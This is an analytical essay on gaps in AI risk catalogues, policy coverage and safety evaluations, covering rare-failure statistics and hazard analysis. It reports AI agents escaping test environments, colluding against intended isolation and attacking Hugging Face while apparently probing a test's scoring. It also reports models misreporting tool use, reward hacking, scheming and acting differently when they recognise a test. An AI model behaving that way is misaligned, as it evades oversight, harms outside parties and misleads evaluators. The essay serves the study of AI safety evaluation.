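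Two teams working separately can also roughly estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one lists 20 hazards and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all hazards, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams have named 25, so about five are missing. This assumes that the teams are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, a hazard that one team struggles to imagine is probably hard for the other as well, so more than five are likely to be missing. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing hazards are trivial or catastrophic.

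Some lists omit failures because analysts assume they can't happen. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that risk assessments of nuclear plants assumed that ageing caused no damage and that reactor pressure vessels couldn't fail. It pointed out that ageing materials had killed four workers, and that a brittle pressure vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. Assuming that a vessel can't fail gives that failure a probability of zero, and readers may not notice unless analysts state the assumption in the safety case.

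Some proposed safety cases for AI systems rely on containing the system or monitoring what it does. Anyone making such a case has to defend the claim that they have identified the ways it could escape or avoid detection. They also need a plan for discovering that they were wrong, including who has the authority to stop the system and how quickly they can do it.

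## Whether AI risk catalogues omit the worst outcomes

A company can check its own list of hazards against dozens of published catalogues of AI risks, but this helps only if the catalogues include the worst outcomes. Because the catalogues list only harms, they can't be used to test the strong claim. They can still show whether the worst harms are missing more often than milder ones.

### What 74 catalogues cover

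Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compare 74 documents that classify AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched an index of academic research and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They also followed citations and asked experts, which brought the total to 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions to predict which records were relevant, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added 31 of the 122 documents that people had recommended since.

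The researchers copied 1,725 risks out of the documents and sorted most of them into 24 categories. Two documents contained nothing they could sort. The other 72 covered an average of 8 categories each, with a range from 1 to 20. The table shows ten of the categories.

| Category of risk | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
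| Loss of privacy | 56% |
| AI that lacks ability or reliability | 56% |
| AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes | 49% |
| Centralization of power | 41% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 26% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 21% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 7% |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% |

Slattery and colleagues also group the categories into seven domains, and more than 75% of the documents cover the one called AI system safety. This domain includes systems that work badly, such as hospital software that puts patients in the wrong order, so the individual categories are more informative. Three of them include the outcomes people usually mean by AI catastrophes: mass harm, AI that pursues its own goals (often called misalignment), and dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, hacking or copying itself. According to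 the researchers' codes for each document, 17 of the 72 documents mention none of these three categories and 55 mention at least one, but only 12 mention all three.

A long catalogue can still miss the worst outcomes. IBM's 2025 catalogue covers 16 of the 24 categories, twice the average, including at least one in every domain. It has no entry in any of those three categories, or in the one on centralization of power. A company that buys office software may have little use for an entry on biological weapons, so IBM's list could be complete enough for its customers. But someone who used it as a general checklist would find few of the most alarming categories. A 2025 paper by Chin on catastrophic risks covers only five categories, but they include mass harm and misalignment.

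Some catalogues are compiled from past incidents, which are good evidence about common harms but can't include a catastrophe that has never happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes one that Li and colleagues built from 499 reported incidents. It covers 15 categories, including mass harm, but neither misalignment nor dangerous capabilities. Another, based on 135 incidents with chatbots, has six categories and leaves out mass harm as well as the other two. The flood plain residents whom Kates studied also made the mistake of relying on past events to judge what could happen.

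The researchers found a similar gap when they built their own categories. They started from a widely cited 2022 classification of risks from language models (AI systems that produce text), partly because it was among the most comprehensive available. When they used it to sort the 1,725 risks, those that most often didn't fit concerned AI system safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance, so they had to add categories for all of these. The 2022 classification was not meant to cover every kind of AI, however.

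### Why a rarely mentioned risk may not be the worst

The counts can't show whether catalogues omit the worst outcomes, because Slattery and colleagues didn't record how severe or likely each risk was. For example, 3% of the documents cover the welfare of AI systems. Its absence from the other 97% could be among the most serious omissions if some AI systems can suffer and companies run millions of copies of them, but it doesn't matter if AI systems can't feel anything.

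Slattery and colleagues also placed each risk in a single category, even if it belonged in several. An entry about a misaligned AI system that builds weapons would therefore count as misalignment or mass harm, but not both. One person coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The researchers left out non-English documents and most documents about a single kind of risk, so they could have left out a paper entirely about human extinction. Some entries, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", described serious harms but were too broad to sort by cause.

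A more basic limitation is that the 24 categories came from the documents. If nobody who wrote a catalogue had thought of a particular danger, the repository would have no category for it and would look just as complete.

The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also rated the severity and likelihood of each risk, which is some of the information the counts lack. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The panel thought 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing one if current trends continued. The table compares the five highest estimates, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, with the repository's counts.

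| Risk | Panel's probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 26% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 60% |
| Centralization of power | 18% | 41% |
| AI arms race | 16.6% | 21% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16–51% |

False information has a range because three of the repository's categories could match it. Depending on which one is right, these five risks appear in 33% to 40% of the documents on average, compared with 35% for all 24 categories. On this rough comparison, the catalogues seem to cover the risks that experts consider most likely to end in catastrophe about as often as the average risk.

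Five risks are too few to prove much, and the averages hide large differences. Dangerous capabilities got the panel's highest estimate, but nearly three-quarters of the documents leave them out. The definition of catastrophe also covers both a very expensive computer failure and the death of most of humanity, so the panel's figures don't identify the worst case. Like the students who saw a shortened diagram of car faults, the panel's members were judging a list that somebody else had drawn up, so a danger missing from its categories could not have received a high rating. Several people also worked on both the repository and the panel study.

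### What laws and policy documents cover

Governments also list AI risks, usually in laws and proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, had a language model rate how well about 1,000 of these documents covered the same 24 categories. The documents came from an archive run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET announced the results in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

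| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Interactions between several AI systems |
| Lack of ability or reliability | Economic and cultural devaluation of human work |
| Loss of privacy | Centralization of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

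This looks more like the suspected pattern. None of the five best-covered categories is among the five the panel considered most dangerous, while centralization of power, which the panel ranked third, is among the least covered. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people took reasonable, cost-effective precautions. Two of those five, centralization of power and environmental harm, are among the categories that the fewest policy documents cover.

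The initiative suggests less worrying explanations. Lawmakers may write about privacy and security because those subjects are more mature, because legal and technical tools for them already exist, or because they fit familiar ideas of what regulation is for. Laws that don't mention AI may also address some of its risks. For example, a government could use competition law to limit the power of a large AI company.

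The data are also biased. Most of the documents are English-language proposals from American governments, mainly at the federal level, so they provide little information about the rest of the world. The language model also tended to overstate coverage when a document used the vocabulary of governance. Almost any AI bill uses such words, which may help explain why governance failure ranked near the top. The initiative itself says the scores indicate only broad patterns.

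### Five extreme outcomes in six catalogues

Broad categories can hide whether a catalogue names a particular disaster. A more direct check is to choose some extreme outcomes and look for each one. The table uses five:

- mass-casualty misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to develop a biological weapon
- loss of control
- human extinction
- permanent concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to take control and nobody can ever remove it
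- suffering on a vast scale, whether among people, animals or AI systems that can feel.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance for organizations on systems that produce text, images and other content. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has contributions from 100 experts. The other three are the MIT repository's own categories, a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and Chin's paper on catastrophic risks.

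The judgements are the author's own reading of Slattery and colleagues' codes and of published accounts of each catalogue's contents. "Yes" means the catalogue has a category for the outcome, and "partly" means it has only a broader or closely related one. A catalogue marked "no" may still mention the outcome in passing.

| Catalogue | Mass-casualty misuse | Loss of control | Human extinction | Permanent concentration of power | Suffering on a vast scale |
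|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025), specified risks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST generative AI profile (2024) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| MIT AI Risk Repository (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Chin (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

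All six catalogues have a category for mass-casualty misuse, and all but NIST's have one for loss of control. This suggests that AI catalogues don't simply avoid frightening subjects. But none has a category for extinction, not even the one specifically about catastrophes.

A catalogue organized by causes can leave out human extinction and still include ways it could happen, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop, just as a list of fire hazards can mention faulty wiring without mentioning death. But "loss of control" then covers everything from an AI agent that ignores one instruction to a system that nobody can ever switch off. A company could prepare for the mild version and believe it had dealt with the whole category. The chatbot team made the same mistake when it pictured only an embarrassing newspaper story.

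Omitting power and suffering is harder to defend in this way, because these outcomes follow less obviously from the dangers the catalogues do name. For example, a group could use AI that obeyed it perfectly to take permanent control. Slattery and colleagues come closest to naming this outcome when they describe how centralized AI could support a totalitarian regime that would be extremely difficult to dismantle, but they put this in the same category as the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that the media and the public give too little attention to how companies or politicians could use AI to hold on to power. As for suffering, the repository's category on AI welfare covers the mistreatment of AI systems that can feel pleasure and pain, but not how many such systems there might be.

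### Reasons for leaving outcomes out

NIST explains that its list is narrow because its profile concentrates on risks for which evidence already existed and sets aside speculative ones that more advanced systems might pose. This rule keeps the profile practical and protects it from the charge of overstating AI catastrophes, but it also excludes unprecedented disasters. A reader who doesn't notice the rule could assume that NIST left out loss of control because it had considered the risk and found it small.

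Broader catalogues also lack evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the International AI Safety Report acknowledges that, for the vast majority of AI risks, there is limited systematic data on how common and severe the harms are. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) argues that nobody can confidently estimate the likelihood and severity of many new AI risks, and that governments should spend less effort on predicting harms and more on making society resilient to them.

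Under the EU Code, providers of the most powerful models must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation (CSET, 2025). The Code deals with omissions from this list by also requiring providers to identify any other systemic risks that their models pose to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must consider what a model can do, what it tends to do and how closely people supervise it, and then write scenarios that show how each risk could cause harm.

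The second duty works much like a catch-all category, but it also requires the company to search for further risks and describe how they would unfold. If the company only had to give "other" a probability, it could write down 1% without looking any further. Searching gives it a better chance of finding a specific outcome, such as the permanent concentration of power. The search still depends on the company's own staff, who may overlook the same risks as whoever wrote the list.

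Outsiders may also find it hard to check the search. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and they need to publish only what is necessary to reduce systemic risk. They also set their own limits on acceptable risk, although they must do so in advance. The Code is voluntary, and Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act.

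Commercial priorities may influence the choice too. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* says leading AI companies have been surprisingly diligent in mapping the risks of their products, but argues that their priorities leave some risks "orphaned". Its author developed the paper from a draft he had produced with an AI model from Anthropic, one of those companies.

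### The Hugging Face attack

A recent event lets us check whether the catalogues included a risk before it occurred. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring worked. Régis and colleagues report that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also escaped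 their testing environments.

The attack was far less severe than the worst case in any catalogue. It is still a useful test of the catalogues because it combined three things they tend to treat separately: the agents worked together, they attacked an outside company, and they did it during testing, before any customer was involved.

Five of the 72 documents mention risks from interactions between AI systems, and all five appeared before the July attack. Slattery and colleagues' summary of those risks includes hidden communication channels and collusion, in which agents cooperate in unwanted ways and get around safeguards. Four of the five documents also cover misalignment, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Each of those four contains most of the elements of the attack, though not necessarily in the same scenario.

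The catalogues mostly missed risks from AI systems interacting before deployment. Slattery and colleagues coded when each risk was supposed to occur, counting a system as deployed once end users, and not just its developers, were using it. Documents in the repository placed 13% of all risks before deployment and 62% after it. The remaining 25% covered both periods or gave no time. Of the roughly 45 risks from several AI systems interacting, only 2%, or about one entry, fell before deployment. That entry probably comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), because that paper covers only this category and has at least one risk placed before deployment.

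Experts had warned about both gaps. In March 2026, four months before the attack, Slattery and colleagues wrote that too much attention to deployed systems could cause people to miss threats from development itself, and that future catalogues might need to cover interactions between AI systems more fully. In late 2025, a member of the expert panel, whom IDM quotes, had worried that if 100 or 200 agents were linked together, nobody would know what was going on. The panel member pictured agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one company's test.

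The attack fits two of the EU Code's specified risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, but so would hundreds of other events, most of them quite different, so the match alone doesn't show that the catalogues anticipated it. A stricter standard is whether an entry would have led someone to take a useful precaution. "Cyberattacks" might prompt a company to test whether a model can hack. A more specific entry, such as "Agents that we are testing might contact each other and attack someone outside", would prompt it to check how well the test environment contains the agents.

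OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, so someone there had evidently considered that they might come into contact with each other. The failure therefore resembles the forgotten assumptions in computer security at least as much as it resembles a risk left off a list. A better catalogue might have helped, but only if someone had checked that the isolation worked because of it.

The attack may also be hard to find in the records that future catalogue writers use. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) note in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that the MIT group's incident data put each event in a single domain, even when it belongs in several. An attack like this one could therefore appear under the misuse of AI or under AI system safety, but not both. The group's severity scale, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, rates the harm each incident caused, from negligible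 to catastrophic, so a near miss that could have killed thousands of people would get the lowest rating for physical harm.

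## Whether AI evaluations test for the worst outcomes

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no test for it when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Developers could also fail to test for much worse outcomes. Most AI risk catalogues name severe dangers in broad terms, but the benchmarks developers most often cite barely test for them. More specialised tests exist, but passing them can be weak evidence of safety if the failure is rare or the model can tell it is being tested.

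### What the popular benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with the EU Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do) that could contribute to severe risks. Leading developers report five of the benchmarks in their own documents. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of questions written by experts. The study used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each of the 194,955 questions by which of the 22 categories it tested.

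It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or autonomous AI research. It also found none about AI systems colluding or coming into conflict, although a group of cooperating agents attacked Hugging Face. Only 5 questions tested autonomy, 15 power-seeking, 17 knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 hacking.

The two versions of the paper give different figures for the leading categories. In the first, the figures are 53.7% for hallucination (stating false information as fact) and 28.9% for discriminatory bias. In the later version, they are 61.6% for hallucination, followed by 31.2% for unreliable performance. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows why they differ. Rows can add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several categories.

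| Benchmark | Questions | Hallucination | Unreliable performance | Discriminatory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | 77% | 24% | 1% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 7% | 1% | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | 83% | 7% | 2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 36% | 73% | under 1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74% | 74% | under 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| **Share of all questions (first version)** | | **53.7%** | **18.6%** | **28.9%** |
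| **Average of the six shares (later version)** | | **61.6%** | **31.2%** | **17.2%** |

The first version counted every question equally, so BBQ, a very large benchmark about social bias, put bias in second place. The later version counts every benchmark equally, which better reflects what benchmark designers emphasise but gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700. The categories with no questions get zero in both versions.

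Those zeros depend on how accurately the language model labelled the questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the model found 76% of the capabilities they had identified. If it did equally well on self-replication, the chance of it missing three such questions would be only about 1%. But the experts' sample can hardly have contained any, so nobody knows how well the model identifies them. Some of its other labels look odd. It labelled exactly 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing for hallucination, and the same number as testing for a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways.

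The paper's totals for whole classes of risk are less convincing. Prandi and colleagues count 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, under loss of control. Of these, 813 concern misalignment, and most of those ask about ethical theories, which leaves 31 for the rest of the category. Just 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The paper's figure for harmful manipulation is 88.2% only because it also includes questions on hallucination and bias.

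The main reply is that nobody designed these benchmarks to detect catastrophes. MMLU consists of academic and professional exam questions, which can't show whether an AI agent would copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues accept that developers also use specialised and often confidential evaluations, some of them by outside groups such as METR and Apollo. Their choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Their six benchmarks didn't include one from SecureBio, which works on biological risks, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using it. Their study therefore can't show that nobody tests for severe risks, but it does show that a company can't rely on good scores in popular benchmarks as evidence that it has assessed them.

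### Tests designed for severe risks

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) found that specialised tests of hacking were fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. The study gives his opinion, not necessarily the Commission's. He cites a survey that includes 144 safety evaluations, but warns that many are very narrow and that many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

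More recently, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and reward hacking, in which it gets a high score without doing the task properly. They set up these tests much like the ones OpenAI reports in its system cards, its published documents on the safety of new models.

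The table combines the tests described in these two papers with the extreme outcomes used earlier to compare catalogues. It adds cyberattacks and manipulation, which the EU Code requires developers to assess.

| Severe outcome | Examples of tests | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Meta's CyberSecEval; tests in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework | How much damage an attack would do |
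| Mass-casualty weapons | MLCommons' AILuminate; RAND's work on biological knowledge | Whether someone could use the answers to build a weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI system tries to get money from another | Whether the same tactics work on people |
| Loss of control | METR's time horizon; OpenAI's tests of scheming | Whether people could stop the system |
| Human extinction | None described | |
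| Permanent concentration of power | None described | |
| Suffering on a vast scale | None described | |

A blank row doesn't prove that no test exists, because developers and government institutes may have tests that neither paper describes. Evaluators can't test for extinction directly, but they can test for abilities that might lead to it. For example, METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete on its own half the time. An agent with a longer horizon could do more without supervision, but the measure doesn't show whether the agent would resist being switched off.

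Concentration of power is harder to test in this way, because an obedient model could pass every test for scheming and still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. A developer could test whether the model would help to plan a coup, but the result would provide little evidence of what would happen if the developer's own managers gave the orders.

Vanschoren suggests giving every general-purpose model a cheap initial screen and reserving expensive tests for models that are highly capable, raise warning signs, or are meant for high-risk uses. But the initial screen would have to detect manipulation and loss of control, the two risks with the least developed tests. If the screen is weak, a dangerous model could skip the expensive tests that might have revealed the danger.

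### Why easy tests are more common

Ease of measurement probably explains part of the imbalance. A developer can test for hallucination with a list of questions, an answer key and software to mark the answers. Testing whether an agent can replicate itself requires a realistic network, hours of computing time and a secure way to contain the agent. Vanschoren describes cost as a significant barrier to wider safety testing. Prandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience" and to the field's history, since researchers were working on bias and false statements long before highly autonomous models existed.

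Neither paper compared the cost of testing each risk with the number of tests for it, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Some of the most important tests may also be missing from public lists because they are kept secret for good reasons. A public set of questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and developers might train their models on the answers to any public test. But outsiders can't check whether secret tests exist or how good they are.

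Some tests could also cause the harm they are meant to detect. If an unreleased model can use live systems during a test, it can leak real data or damage real files. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the systems' replies, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When this simulator had extra help, such as a copy of the original code, a judge model identified the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, however, so a different judge might have detected flaws that this one missed.

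### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the chatbot team does test for fatal advice, and its chatbot gives such advice once in every 10,000 answers. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a chatbot gives a fatal answer an average of once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 1,000 tests find none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The team would probably see a perfect result and release the chatbot, which would then give about 1,000 fatal answers in its first 10 million uses.

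| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failures | Expected failures in 10 million uses | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 3,000,000 |

The last column uses the rule that if *n* tests show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This bound is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests, equals 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, so *pn* is about 3. The chatbot team's 500 clean answers therefore could not rule out a failure rate of 0.6%. With 1,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

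The rule assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that whoever marks the answers notices every failure. If the marker notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Random testing misses rare failures whether they are mild or severe, so these misses don't directly support the strong claim. But severity determines how low a failure rate has to be. A team that can tolerate a clumsy answer once in 1,000 uses needs 3,000 tests without a failure, while a team that can tolerate a fatal answer only once in 10 million uses needs 30 million. A team that spends the same effort on both will know far less about whether the fatal failure is acceptably rare. Common failures are also easier to find and fix before release, so the failures that remain will tend to be rare.

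Even very rare failures matter when a model is widely used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues say in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people send language models billions of queries a day. At one billion queries, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen about 1,000 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

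### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it on another try. Angell and colleagues tested this on five small models trained to behave safely, using 313 harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When each model gave one answer per question, the safest gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the questions and the least safe to 16.6%. When each model gave 10,000 answers per question, the same two models gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% and 99.5% of the questions.

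Mistakes by the AI model that marked the answers could account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if every answer was safe. But if it made mistakes equally often for all five models, they could account for at most the 17.9% it flagged for the safest model, and most of the increase for the least safe model would be real.

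Testing each question once can also make the less safe model look safer. One version of Llama initially gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per question.

Few developers can generate 10,000 answers to every question, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the change. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version will give it about 50 times. Each of these counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give that answer. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's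 rate. Ordinary sampling would usually miss this answer in 500 attempts.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack, and it can't count a kind of harm that the marker doesn't recognise. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Such methods can still fail badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that an earlier method often found no input that triggered the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. A team could easily mistake that estimate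 for proof of safety.

Small changes in wording can also make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase the harmful questions without trying to trick anyone. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from one model rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one version of a question may therefore poorly predict what happens when thousands of people ask it in their own words.

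### Forecasting from small samples

A developer can also try to predict rare failures from less rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each test question's probability of producing a bad answer, even if no bad answer had appeared. They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows.

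Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a dangerous answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will fall by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions, and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. This would give a developer a reason to delay the release even if they had seen no dangerous answers.

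Jones and colleagues tested this with questions designed to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the worst question were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. It also gave fairly accurate forecasts of how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or move its own data elsewhere, but only in multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can do these things.

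A forecast that is off by a factor of ten could predict 100 failures when there are 1,000, but a rough warning is more useful than a clean test result that misses the problem. A greater weakness is that the method assumes people will keep asking the same kinds of questions after release. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. The forecast also covers only behaviour that someone has already decided to measure.

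Williams and colleagues used real conversations to deal with part of this problem. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They then measured how often the new replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared these rates with those after release. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

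When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual difficult questions cover only the kinds that involve forbidden content, such as sexual material. For those kinds, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time, and predictions from the difficult questions were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the estimated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the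 real product.

Their method can also find failures that nobody has listed. In a retrospective check, an automated search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released the first model that did it. But calculator hacking was relatively common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is again about 90%. They suggest including more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Even that wouldn't help if the new model had a dangerous ability that no one had tried to use in the older conversations.

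### When a model recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real users. It judged 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests to be tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

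This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it usually considers whether it is being tested or changes its behaviour as a result. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases on tests for scheming and reward hacking, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI says on its alignment research site that such awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

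Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise fails once in 100 attempts. In 1,000 tests, it would fail to recognise only about ten, so it has a 90% chance of a perfect score. After a perfect score, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below 0.3%. If it mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, it will still fail in about 0.95% of real uses, or 95,000 times in 10 million. More tests of the same kind would help only because the model doesn't recognise a few of them. Tests could also overstate the failure rate if a model is more willing to do something harmful when it recognises that the situation is artificial.

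The problem may be worse in tests for severe outcomes. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being supervised in 62% to 76% of cases in the tests for scheming and reward hacking, compared with less than 1% in some ordinary tests of ability. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developer has to give it a chance to do so, and such a convenient opportunity may itself look like a test.

Simulations built from real conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But few users give a chatbot a realistic opportunity to cause a disaster, so a developer who tests only with their conversations will rarely see what the model would do if it had that opportunity. To test for that, someone still has to imagine the disaster first and then invent a situation in which the model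 could cause it.

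## Whether engineering hazard analysis finds more failures

Engineers use procedures to identify possible failures, so that the list depends less on what someone happens to think of. Four common ones are fault tree analysis, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook. In each, analysts work through a system piece by piece. If people leave out failures mostly because nothing reminds them, these procedures should help.

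The methods are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a company that runs care homes gives an AI agent control of its accounts inbox. The agent reads each email, picks out the invoices, checks that the supplier is on an approved list and tells the bank to pay. A finance manager has to approve payments above $5,000, and every evening the agent sends her a summary of what it has paid. Fraud is the obvious danger, but a resident could also die if the agent stopped paying the supplier that delivers oxygen.

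### Fault trees

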